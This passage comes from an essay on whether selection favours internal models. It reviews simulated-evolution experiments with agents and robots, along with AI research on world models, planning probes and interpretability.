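R subtracts the information in the current sensor readings, but not the information in earlier ones. An internal unit that copied the last reading would have a positive R whenever that reading contained information about the block that the current one lacks. For example, if the outermost left sensor was active a moment ago and both left sensors are active now, the copy reveals which way a block is drifting over a stationary agent. If the agent uses the copy, it fits the working definition of a representation, but keeping it is much simpler than working out where the block will land.

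Of the present and the two previous time steps, the internal states carried the most information about the world two steps ago and the least about the present. Marstaller and colleagues attribute this to the time that the networks need to process what they sense. Part of the higher score for the past could also be a record of old sensations, because one of the four features of the world used to calculate R was whether any sensor was active. The current sensor readings fully determine this feature, so remembering it adds nothing to R for the present, but it can add to R for an earlier moment once the readings have changed.

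One of the perfect networks shows how simple the memory could be. Its sixth unit switches on if an outer sensor is active and the fourth unit is off. It then keeps itself on after the sensor is no longer active, until the fourth unit switches it off. Several other units take its state as input. A single rule both sets and holds this state. A mutation that made a gate write its output back to one of its own inputs might create such a rule in one step. So the parts of a memory can sometimes arise together, though this doesn't show that neurons could acquire a memory as easily.

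The network's internal units also receive input from its motors, so the agent has information about its own last movement. This could help because the way a block appears to move depends on how the agent is moving. An animal gets much the same information from a copy of a motor command.

Beyond this, the networks are hard to interpret. Some units carry information about one feature, others about several, and a pair of units can carry more together than the two do separately. R alone can't establish whether a particular memory guides the agent, but we could test this by changing the memory halfway through a fall. If we switched the agent's record of the block's direction from right to left and the agent then went to the wrong place, the record would be functioning as a representation.

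### Could a smooth average hide sudden jumps?

The curves for success and R are averages over 200 lineages, and an average can rise smoothly even if every lineage changes abruptly. Suppose each lineage jumps from 0 bits to 1 bit in a single mutation, at a random time during the 10,000 generations. After 2,500 generations, about 50 of the 200 lineages would have jumped, and the average would be about 0.25 bits. The average would rise in an almost straight line over the whole run, even though every agent had either 0 bits or 1 bit.

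Large jumps were possible in these experiments. Each new genome had a 5% chance of containing an extra copy of a stretch of 256 to 512 positions, inserted at a random point. A stretch that long can contain an entire logic gate.

A jump isn't necessarily a problem for the evolutionary argument, however. The objection about incipient stages holds only if the first useful version is too complicated to arise by chance. Even a crude addition, such as a single unit that stores whether a sensor was recently active, could be an abrupt change to a network that had no memory.

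Individual lineages would provide the most useful evidence. Marstaller and colleagues plot how the information carried by each unit changes over the generations in one lineage. We'd also want to know whether agents became more successful each time R increased, or whether new memories were useless at first and became useful later. We could check this in the simulation because the line of descent includes every ancestor of the final agent.

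The line of descent includes only ancestors, so if crude memories often appeared and led agents to catch the wrong blocks, those agents would usually have died out without leaving a trace in it. To find out how often a crude memory is harmful, someone would have to examine the failed branches too.

### Robots that lose their senses

Gigliotta, Pezzulo and Nolfi (2011), in *Evolution of a predictive internal model in an embodied and situated agent*, went further than partly hiding a falling block and cut off their simulated robots' senses altogether for a while. The robots had to keep up a periodic behaviour that depended on the context, and some of them evolved an internal model that let them continue when they could sense nothing. These robots behaved in much the same way with and without their senses, and switching between the two didn't disrupt them.

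The model predicted how the next sensation would affect the robot's behaviour, but not the exact sensor values. For example, a robot might turn left whenever any of its three front sensors detects a wall. During a blind period, it needs an internal state that makes it turn left at the right time. It doesn't matter whether that state resembles a wall on the left, a wall in the middle or no wall the robot has ever sensed.

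Gigliotta and colleagues suggest that internal models may have arisen to support behaviour and later taken on other cognitive functions. Their robots show that internal models can evolve to support behaviour. They analysed some of the best robots, so we can't tell from that analysis how often selection would produce such a model.

An earlier experiment shows more clearly why accuracy might not matter much. In *Internal simulation of perception*, Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow (2005) tested Hesslow's theory that thought is simulated behaviour and perception. They first evolved controllers for a small simulated robot that had to follow corridors without collisions and predict its next sensor readings as accurately as possible. Then they cut off its sensor readings for ten steps at a time and fed it its own predictions instead.

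The robot did badly. In the illustrated run, it twice failed to start a turn in time and once turned the wrong way, although it did complete one turn it had already begun. Its sensors could detect a wall only within about one body-width, so the front sensors were rarely active. The controllers had learned to predict that the front sensors wouldn't change, which was usually correct but useless at a corner.

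Suppose the front sensors are active on 2 steps in every 100. A controller that always predicts no wall is right 98% of the time, but crashes at every corner when blind. A second controller predicts a wall on those two steps and on the three steps before them. It is right only 97% of the time, but it turns at the corners, slightly early. Selection would favour the second controller if it rewarded getting round corners, but not if it rewarded accurate prediction.

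Ziemke and colleagues then scored controllers only on how well the robot moved when blindfolded. Some robots managed hundreds of steps, including several turns that each took many steps. The inputs they generated for themselves did not closely resemble real sensor readings.

The comparison was imperfect because the second experiment also used a different kind of network, a longer-range sensor, and a simpler world of four equally long corridors. In such a regular world, an internal rhythm with the right period might be enough to get a robot round. Even so, the result fits well with that of Gigliotta and colleagues. Gärdenfors expected selection to make the inner world agree "sufficiently" with the outer one and, judging by these robots, very slight agreement can be enough.

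This is limited evidence about how prediction originated, because Ziemke and colleagues built in a separate module whose output replaced sensory input whenever the robot was blind. Selection determined what the module produced, but the module and its connections did not have to evolve.

### Agents that change what they sense

Simulated creatures don't always evolve a predictive model even when one would solve their problem perfectly. Garner and Egbert (2022), in *Embodiment enables non-predictive ways of coping with self-caused sensory stimuli*, evolved a two-wheeled robot that had to approach a light using two light sensors. The difficulty was that each motor also stimulated the sensor on its own side, so the robot received

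signal = 0.5 × light + 0.5 × interference from the motor

The standard solution would be to predict the interference from the motor command and subtract it, as von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed for flies. Garner and Egbert made this possible by giving the controller access to its own motor signals and a network that could in principle calculate the interference.

They first evolved robots without interference. The best robot drove backwards when it couldn't see the light, since the light was probably behind it. When the light came into view, it drove forwards until the light disappeared again. Because it turned by different amounts in the two directions, it ended up circling close to the light. The basic strategy doesn't require the robot to remember where the light was, because the lack of a sensor signal is itself a cue.

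Then they let these robots evolve with three kinds of interference.

When the motors caused interference only above half power, the best robot kept its left motor below that level and moved more slowly than it could have by predicting the interference and subtracting it. In some trials it also circled with its left sensor facing the light and let the right motor swamp the right sensor, which it didn't need.

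When any motor activity caused interference, the best robot timed the strongest bursts of its right motor to coincide with flashes of light on its right sensor, so the interference amplified the signal instead of hiding it. The robot had come to depend on the interference. When Garner and Egbert removed it, the robot approached the light from only 2 of 12 starting positions.

In the third case, the interference rose and fell continually, at a rate that depended on the motors. The best robot's motor activity kept the interference changing quickly, while its movement made the light signal change more slowly. The network could then use this difference in speed to tell the two apart.

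Garner and Egbert started each population from robots that could already approach the light, so small adjustments to existing behaviour may have been easier to evolve than a predictive circuit. The same would be true of real animals, which inherit a working body and habits from their ancestors. However, Garner and Egbert examined only the best robot in each case, and a harder task or a different starting point might have led to prediction.

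These results weaken the idea that animals had to evolve forward models to cope with the effects of their own movements. They are less relevant to whether animals needed to represent absent predators. Garner and Egbert agree that their task isn't "representation-hungry" in Clark and Toribio's sense, and regard this as part of their point that a problem that seems to require an internal model may not require one if the agent can change its own sensations.

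They also describe an experiment by Randall Beer and Paul Williams (2015) that comes closer to the question. A simulated robot had to remember a cue and compare it with something that appeared later. When the robot could move, it used its position relative to its surroundings as the memory. For instance, it might move further to one side for a larger cue, and its position would then affect what it saw next. When Beer and Williams stopped the robot from moving during the cue, its network kept the information in its internal activity instead.

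### From reacting to predicting

Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami (2019), in *Reactive, Proactive, and Inductive Agents*, propose how prediction might begin as a by-product. Their proposal is based on experiments with learning in small networks of simulated neurons and in cultures of living neurons. They didn't evolve any agents, and they call their account of how prediction came to guide action "purely speculative".

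In these networks, a connection becomes stronger if the first neuron fires just before the second, and weaker if it fires just after. This simple rule lets a robot learn to turn away from a wall. Contact with the wall stimulates the network, turning stops the stimulation, and the connections that led to the turn become stronger. The robot only reacts, because it has to reach the wall before it turns.

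A network of three simulated neurons could also learn that one stimulus follows another. Two of the neurons received the two stimuli. The third, an inhibitory neuron between them, came to fire just before the second stimulus and suppress its effect. Preliminary results suggest that the network can't learn this if the interval between the stimuli is too long.

Sinapayen and colleagues suggest that selection first favoured larger networks because they allowed more varied reactions. Large networks of excitatory neurons tend to become overactive, so selection then favoured inhibitory neurons, which reduce this activity. Some of these neurons would have learned to predict stimuli, although the animal did not yet use the predictions. Later, mutations that connected the predictions to behaviour would have been useful.

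If this is right, the earliest predictions didn't need to improve an animal's chances of survival, because the neurons that made them were already useful for something else. This would be worth testing with simulated evolution by rewarding networks only for reacting, then checking whether the inhibitory neurons in the successful networks had begun to predict anything.

However, the mechanism works only if the second stimulus follows the first after a nearly constant delay, within the few hundredths of a second over which the connections change. A stoat may appear at any time after a rustle, or not at all. Sinapayen and colleagues mention that a sustained response to the first stimulus could bridge a longer gap, in which case a lingering signal would again be important.

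They also define a prediction as internal information with the same content as a later input. By that definition, the robots of Gigliotta and colleagues and of Ziemke and colleagues were hardly predicting, since what they generated didn't match what they would have sensed. Defining prediction by whether the internal state leads to suitable behaviour would be a better guide to what selection could favour.

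### Which tasks produce internal models?

Across these tasks, agents kept information inside themselves when they couldn't recover it by moving.

| Task | Could the agent get what it needed by moving? | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Catching or avoiding falling blocks | Only partly, since direction takes at least two readings | Memory of recent readings |
| Continuing a behaviour with no sensation | No | Internal states that stood in for sensations |
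| Following a corridor blindfolded | No | Self-generated inputs unlike real ones |
| Comparing a cue with a later object, free to move | Yes | Memory in the robot's position |
| Comparing a cue with a later object, unable to move during the cue | No | Memory in the network |
| Approaching a light despite interference | Yes | Movements that changed the interference or the signal |

The tasks differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive. Beer and Williams's two conditions are the best evidence for it because they differed mainly in whether the robot could move during the cue.

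If the pattern holds for animals, we shouldn't expect evolution to favour internal representations whenever a predator is hidden. A mouse that can safely look up after a rustle may need little more than a tendency to do so. A representation is more useful if looking takes too long or gives the mouse away, or if something blocks the view. This applies to a tit that hears a snake alarm while inside its nest cavity, and to a mouse hiding from a stoat that has gone behind a log.

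It is fair to object that the designers built in the need for a model. Marstaller and colleagues gave their agents a blind spot and made the blocks fall diagonally, whereas in an earlier version of the task by Beer, the objects fell straight down and agents could succeed without memory. Gigliotta and colleagues removed sensation altogether. So it isn't surprising that success required some internal state. The more informative result is that random mutation and selection for success could produce one. Real predators also go out of sight, so a task in which things disappear from view isn't unrealistic merely because somebody designed it.

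A bigger problem is that Marstaller and colleagues gave every agent ten internal units that it could use without penalty. The blocks also always moved in straight lines, the sensors never gave false readings, and one more correct decision gave an agent a 21% advantage over an otherwise equal rival. A real mouse's neurons use energy, and most of the rustling it hears isn't made by a stoat. A more demanding simulation would penalise agents for each unit they used, add misleading cues, and vary how often the target disappeared. If memory still evolved when disappearances were rare and the penalty was high, crude representations would look much easier to evolve than the objection implies.

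## Are the world models in trained AI systems there because prediction is useful?

Some neural networks trained to play games or write text contain a world model, meaning internal information about how the environment changes that is sufficient to predict the results of actions. If these networks have world models because prediction helped them succeed, that is further evidence that selection could favour prediction in animals. Researchers use the term "world model" loosely, though. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that they apply it to video generators, learned simulators, and even policies, which are rules for choosing actions.

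### Trained to predict or trained to succeed

A network's training often explains why it can predict. Large language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in a text. As Zhu points out, texts describe many actions and their consequences, so learning to predict words may also give a network information about the world. But a network scored on its predictions was bound to become good at predicting, whereas an animal benefits from a correct prediction only if it does something useful with it.

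Other systems have a world model because their designers decided to include one. The game-playing program MuZero searches through possible futures using an explicit model of its environment, much as Mugan and MacIver's prey did. This shows what a model can be good for, but it doesn't show whether one would arise without being designed in.

Systems rewarded only for success are much closer to animals. In model-free reinforcement learning, a network acts and receives a score, and training strengthens the connections that led to higher scores. The score doesn't depend on whether the network predicted anything. If a world model appears anyway, either it raised the score (selection for the model) or it accompanied something else that did (selection of the model, but not for it).

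Gradient training only partly resembles natural selection. Mutation makes random changes and selection keeps the successful ones, whereas gradient training estimates, for every connection, whether a slight change would raise the score, and adjusts all the connections together. A new mutation with a 2% advantage usually disappears by chance, but gradient training can build steadily on an equally small improvement if its estimates aren't too noisy. Extra units also don't usually lower a network's score, so a useless model could persist more easily in a network than in a mouse.

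Neither training nor natural selection will push a half-formed world model towards completion if it makes no difference to the network's score or the animal's fitness. So the objection that crude early models would have been useless applies to networks too, and is much easier to test in them.

### Filling in missing observations

Freeman, Metz and Ha (*Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, 2019) tried to make prediction useful without rewarding it. At each time step, their agent saw its surroundings with a fixed probability. Otherwise it received a substitute, which an internal network generated from the previous observation (real or generated) and the agent's last action. The agent had no signal indicating which observations were real. Training adjusted the agent and its internal network together, using only the reward for the task.

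Their training method was fairly close to evolution. It scored a population of slightly different networks, 384 in one task, and moved the population's average towards the networks that did better.

In that task, a cart had to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. The agents still managed this when they saw only 10% of the time steps, and they succeeded about half the time when they saw 5%. At 5%, an agent goes an average of 19 steps between observations, acting on substitutes.

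To find out what the internal networks had learned, Freeman and colleagues trained new controllers entirely in simulations run by these networks, then tested the controllers on the real task. Some networks from agents that had seen about 3% to 5% of the steps produced controllers that could swing up the real pole and balance it briefly. These models were far from perfect. In one, the pole balanced at a tilt.

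Networks from agents that had seen more of the steps were less likely to work for this purpose. Freeman and colleagues explain that those agents didn't need a model, so they never learned one. This is good evidence that the models were there because they were useful. If prediction were just a by-product of learning to control a pole, it should have appeared no matter how often the agents could look.

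They also trained some networks explicitly to predict the next observation. The best models from agents rewarded only for success were better for training new controllers than an explicit predictor of the same size, but not better than one ten times as wide. A small network can't capture everything, and rewarding success seems to have made it capture what mattered for the task. An agent can easily keep an upright pole balanced with only occasional observations, so the models mostly captured the harder part, which is swinging the pole up.

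The models in two other tasks had different flaws. In a driving game, agents that saw 30% of the frames could get round the track with occasional errors. The model predicted upcoming bends, but it tended to leave out the car's forward motion unless a bend was in view, and it sometimes predicted a bend that wasn't there until a real frame corrected it. In a grid containing apples to collect and fires to avoid, a typical model reliably predicted what the agent would see after moving down or right, but not after moving up or left.

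An easier task can be done with a much worse model. If the pole starts nearly upright, a controller has to push against its lean and its motion, and a wide range of pushes will keep it up. Freeman and colleagues showed that a controller chosen to balance an imaginary pole, described by random equations, has a good chance of balancing the real one. The random equations predict nothing correctly, but they work because many different poles can be balanced with roughly the same response, just as a mouse with one burrow should run to it wherever the stoat is.

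As with the blindfolded robots, the designers supplied the separate network that filled the gaps, so training didn't have to produce that arrangement.

### Does general competence require a model?

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, even if it can see everything in it. They offer this as an answer to Brooks's view that an agent can use the world itself as its model.

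Their goals consist of sub-goals to achieve in order, and the number of sub-goals is the depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer. An agent counts as general, up to depth n, if for every such goal

probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible probability of success

where δ is the agent's failure rate. With δ = 0.1, it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent would.

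The proof recovers a model of the environment from the agent's choices. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 30% of the time. We ask a robot to pull the lever 100 times and give it two ways to succeed. It can press a green button first and succeed if the door opens at most k times, or press a red button first and succeed if the door opens more than k times. A perfect robot presses red for every k up to 29 and green from 30 onwards, because at 30 "at most k" becomes the more likely outcome. We can read the 30% off the point where it switches, without looking inside the robot or watching it pull the lever.

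We can learn almost as much from a mediocre robot. Even if it succeeds only half as often as the best possible robot, it can press the wrong button only when the two outcomes are similarly likely, which here means when k is between 28 and 31. For any other k, the wrong button would give it less than half the best possible chance of success.

If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular result, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate recovered in this way satisfies

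error ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a result with a probability of 0.3, this gives:

| Depth of goals | Success relative to the best possible | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 90% | 0.22 |
| 101 | 90% | 0.07 |
| 1,001 | 90% | 0.02 |
| 1,001 | 10% | 0.06 |

An agent that usually fails at very long tasks must therefore have a world model about as accurate as that of an agent that usually succeeds at moderately long ones. But the bound is weak for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001, as the appearance of a stoat may well have, an agent with 90% relative success at depth 101 could misestimate that probability by almost 0.005, so the theorem doesn't rule out an agent that treats the event as impossible.

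The theorem requires an agent to meet the standard on every goal in a set, but this condition may be stronger than necessary. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, yet the average error in the recovered model still fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

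Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need a model. If one button never opens a door and another sometimes does, pressing the second is the best choice whether it works 1% or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, the behaviour of even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities. A mouse that only has to choose the better response to a rustle is in much the same position, which fits the earlier finding that a reflex can be enough.

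They suggest that their theorem could "explain away" theories that trace human-like cognitive abilities to particular pressures, such as uncertain resources or complex social lives. An animal that has to get many-step tasks right the first time, because mistakes could kill it, would need a world model whatever the source of the pressure. The other theories still seem to be needed, because the theorem covers what an animal must know if it can achieve a wide range of distant goals, but not why some animals came to have such goals when bacteria and nematodes do well without them.

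### Is it a model that the agent uses?

A robot that couldn't predict anything could instead consult an enormous table listing what to do for every goal and every sequence of past events. We could recover the 30% from its choices just as easily. The information must have got into the table somehow, perhaps through very long trial and error, but the robot wouldn't predict the door when it pressed a button. Richens and colleagues accept this limit, saying their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

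They criticise an older result on similar grounds. The "good regulator" theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) is famous for supposedly showing that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller responds to each state in a fixed way. A controller that does the same thing in every state would meet that condition, but it doesn't seem to be a model of anything.

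This kind of model also differs from a representation of an absent thing. Marstaller and colleagues' measure R would exclude knowledge of the probability that a lever opens a door because that probability, like the general appearance of snakes, is the same on every occasion. And the agents in the original theorem can see their whole environment, so only the future is absent to them.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything and agents that choose partly at random. For agents that choose partly at random, the failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent that always tossed a coin to choose between the buttons would succeed at least half as often as the best possible one, and its choices would reveal nothing about any world model it had.

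Cifuentes also shows that the agent needn't be so general. It is enough to offer it pairs of simple goals, such as the door opening once or staying shut several times in a row. Suppose the robot prefers trying for three failures in a row to trying for one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row. If its choices are optimal, then

(1 − P)³ ≥ P ≥ (1 − P)⁴

so P lies between about 0.28 and 0.32.

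Extending the theorem to hidden surroundings doesn't show that capable agents must keep track of hidden things, as Cifuentes explains. The goals in the proof have no time limit, so once the agent has pressed a button, wandering at random is an optimal way to pursue them. The agent needs to know only the odds, and it can even achieve a goal without realising it. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, the result no longer holds, because an agent that can't observe anything could be optimal while knowing nothing about the world. So the theorem gives us no reason to think that a capable mouse must know which end of a log a stoat is behind.

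Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the idea of general competence itself. They prove that an imperfect agent that chooses by its present state alone will fail any fixed standard once the goals are deep enough. For example, if an agent is 1% less likely than the best possible agent to complete a certain step, and a goal requires that step 500 times, its chance of success is 0.99⁵⁰⁰ times the best agent's, or less than 1% of it. This suggests that real agents will be competent at some goals and hopeless at others, but it doesn't refute Richens and colleagues, whose theorem applies up to a chosen depth.

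Lu and colleagues therefore look for the parts of the environment that an agent has learned well, and prove a tighter error bound for those parts. In one comparison at depth 100, the new bound limits the error to 0.67%, while the earlier formula allows 5.31%. But their procedure requires the true probabilities, and it accepts only parts where the agent's choices are consistent with them. This makes it useful for checking an agent in a simulator, but less impressive as a way to discover what the agent has learned.

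Outside those parts, behaviour can mislead us about an agent's world model. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly at a set of goals, we can always construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as good. An agent that goes the wrong way might have a wrong model or might plan badly with an accurate one, so we have to examine its internals to tell which.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

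Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the internals of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. The network had no built-in world model, and it was rewarded for playing well, not for predicting.

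Bush and colleagues tried to predict two facts about each square from the network's internal activity: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. They used linear probes, which are classifiers too simple to compute a plan. Probes given the network's activity did far better than similar probes given only the board.

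Together, the answers for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network built these routes in stages, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It sometimes began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps at the start, the plans became more accurate, as we'd expect if the network was using the time to search.

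The network could still represent a plan without using it, just as a call can leave a trace in a bird's brain after the bird has stopped using it. To check, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the network's activity so that it represented the long route. The player then took the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which of the network's three layers they altered. Random alterations of a similar size produced this in 28% to 34% of attempts. Rerouting a box was harder, with success rates of 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 31% for random alterations.

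This is much stronger evidence than the choice of a button. The network represents what it and the boxes will do later, and changing that representation changes what the player does. It also seems to evaluate alternatives, which is close to planning in the sense used here. Bush and colleagues mention that networks of this kind outperform MuZero at Sokoban, so a built-in model isn't always an advantage.

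The design of the network may have made planning easier to learn. Its internal activity forms a grid with the same layout as the board, and it runs three rounds of computation before each move. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, where a player has to avoid ghosts, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The whole Sokoban board is also visible throughout the game, so playing it doesn't require memory of anything out of sight.

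### Networks trained to predict

The best-known example of a language model looking ahead comes from Anthropic, whose researchers studied in 2025 how its model Claude completes a rhyming couplet. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that words rhyming with "grab it" were already active inside the model at the break between the lines. The researchers had guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought.

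When the researchers suppressed the internal state for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. They also inserted a state for a different word in a sample of 25 poems. The model ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases, often changing the rest of the line to fit. So the state carries information about a word the model hasn't written yet, and it guides what the model writes.

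Training to predict the next word doesn't directly reward a model for naming a word seven places ahead. But a human poet who plans to end a line with "rabbit" will often choose earlier words to suit it, so a model that represents the rhyme in advance can predict those words better. Training therefore plausibly favoured this representation because it helped the model predict text, rather than survive. Later training may also have contributed, because companies usually train language models further after they have learned to predict text.

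Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a deeper model of whatever produced the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict the paths of planets in solar systems it hadn't been trained on. The orbits all followed Newton's laws, so a network that had learned those laws should easily learn to calculate the gravitational force on a planet. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on a small number of examples of this force, but its predictions of the force were poor. When they looked for a formula that fitted those predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity that changed depending on which data they used.

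Something similar happened with the board game Othello. A network trained to predict legal moves tended to treat two positions alike if they allowed the same next moves, even if the pieces were arranged differently. Grouping positions this way is enough to list legal moves, but it discards information that other tasks would need.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that these networks rely on heuristics specific to each task. The networks may still have had useful models. The orbit network clearly had some way of predicting where a planet would go next, and nothing in its training required it to represent forces. The result concerns networks trained on narrow data, and may not apply to much larger systems with more varied training. But it fits the evidence from the blindfolded robots that training can leave out whatever doesn't affect the score.

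### Does a partial model already help?

Freeman and colleagues' models were crude in some of the ways that matter for animals. The model with the tilted pole was imprecise, the road model was unreliable because it predicted bends that weren't there, and the grid model was accurate for some moves and inaccurate for others. All were good enough for agents to do fairly well.

They could be this crude because real observations kept correcting them. Suppose a model's estimate drifts by 1% at each step. An agent that sees 30% of the steps goes a little over two steps between observations, on average, so little error builds up. If it sees only 5%, the average gap is about 19 steps and the error reaches about 19%. A crude model therefore helps most when observations are frequent enough to correct it but too rare to rely on alone. A mouse that catches glimpses of a stoat in long grass is in roughly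 this situation.

A patchy model can be good enough if it is accurate where the agent needs it. Lu and colleagues gave simulated agents incomplete models of a maze with 625 positions. An agent found a nearly perfect route to a key and a door in parts of the maze it modelled well, but it wandered and often got stuck in loops when its goal required a pen and paper in parts it modelled badly. The agents were given their models, so this result isn't evidence about how models arise.

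Richens and colleagues' formula is also compatible with gradual improvement. If we turn it round, it gives a ceiling on an agent's competence:

1 − δ ≤ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1) × error²)

In the lever example, suppose the true probability is 0.3 and the goals have depth 101. If the agent's choices imply a probability that is wrong by 0.2, it can't be sure of more than about 10% of the best possible success on every goal. If they are wrong by 0.1, that limit rises to 42%, and once the error is down to 0.06, it no longer imposes a limit. So a model doesn't suddenly go from worthless to useful as it becomes more accurate. But a higher limit only makes more success possible, and an agent could improve its model and do no better if it didn't use the improvement.

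The Sokoban results are less encouraging. Bush and colleagues saved copies of the network at 50 points early in its training. For each copy, they measured how well the probes could decode its plans and how many more puzzles it solved when given five extra steps of computation. The two measures were strongly correlated, but a copy reliably benefited from the extra steps only once its plans were fairly well formed.

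This isn't necessarily the threshold that the objection predicts, because the measurements concern the benefit of extra thinking, and a rough plan could help in other ways before extra thinking does. Even the finished network's plans often had gaps, such as a missing step in an otherwise complete route, and it could revise them after every move. A plan that is right about only the next two pushes is still useful if the player will plan again afterwards.

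None of these experiments quite answers the question, because most of them examined finished networks. A fairly simple experiment could address it: researchers could save the internal model at many points in training, connect each version to the same finished controller, and measure the score. If the score rises as soon as the model predicts slightly better than chance, training could have built the model up gradually. If the score stays flat until the model is nearly complete, something other than the model's usefulness must explain the early stages. The controller would need some retraining with each version, since one trained with a good model might rely too heavily on a bad one.

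### Removing the model

The most direct way to find out whether a network uses a model is to remove the model and see how much worse the network does. Switching off the units involved could also disrupt other things they do, so it would be better to replace only the predictive information, for instance by inserting the plan from a different puzzle, and compare the drop in performance with that from an equally large random change. If a network solves 90% of its puzzles normally, 85% after a random change and 50% after its plans are swapped, then about 35 percentage points of its success depend on having the right plan.

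Agents that act on a model's predictions when observations are missing should be compared with an agent that keeps receiving the last thing it saw. If that agent did just as well in the driving game, the model's predictions would add nothing beyond memory.

However, removing a finished model shows only what it is useful for now. It might have begun as a by-product and become useful later, as Sinapayen and colleagues propose for the first predictive neurons. To find out why it appeared, researchers would have to intervene during training. They could let a network learn normally but stop the predictive information from affecting its actions. If the information still appeared, it would be a by-product of learning something else. They could also vary how useful prediction is and see whether the model appears only when it is needed. Freeman and colleagues in effect did this by varying how often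 their agents could look.

The same test would be worth running on a network with no separate module for predictions, in a world where predators go behind objects instead of vanishing at random. Some networks would train where the best escape route depends on where the predator was last seen, and others where one route is always best. If the hidden predator's position could be read from the first group of networks but not the second, the obvious explanation would be that networks learn to represent it when it is useful.
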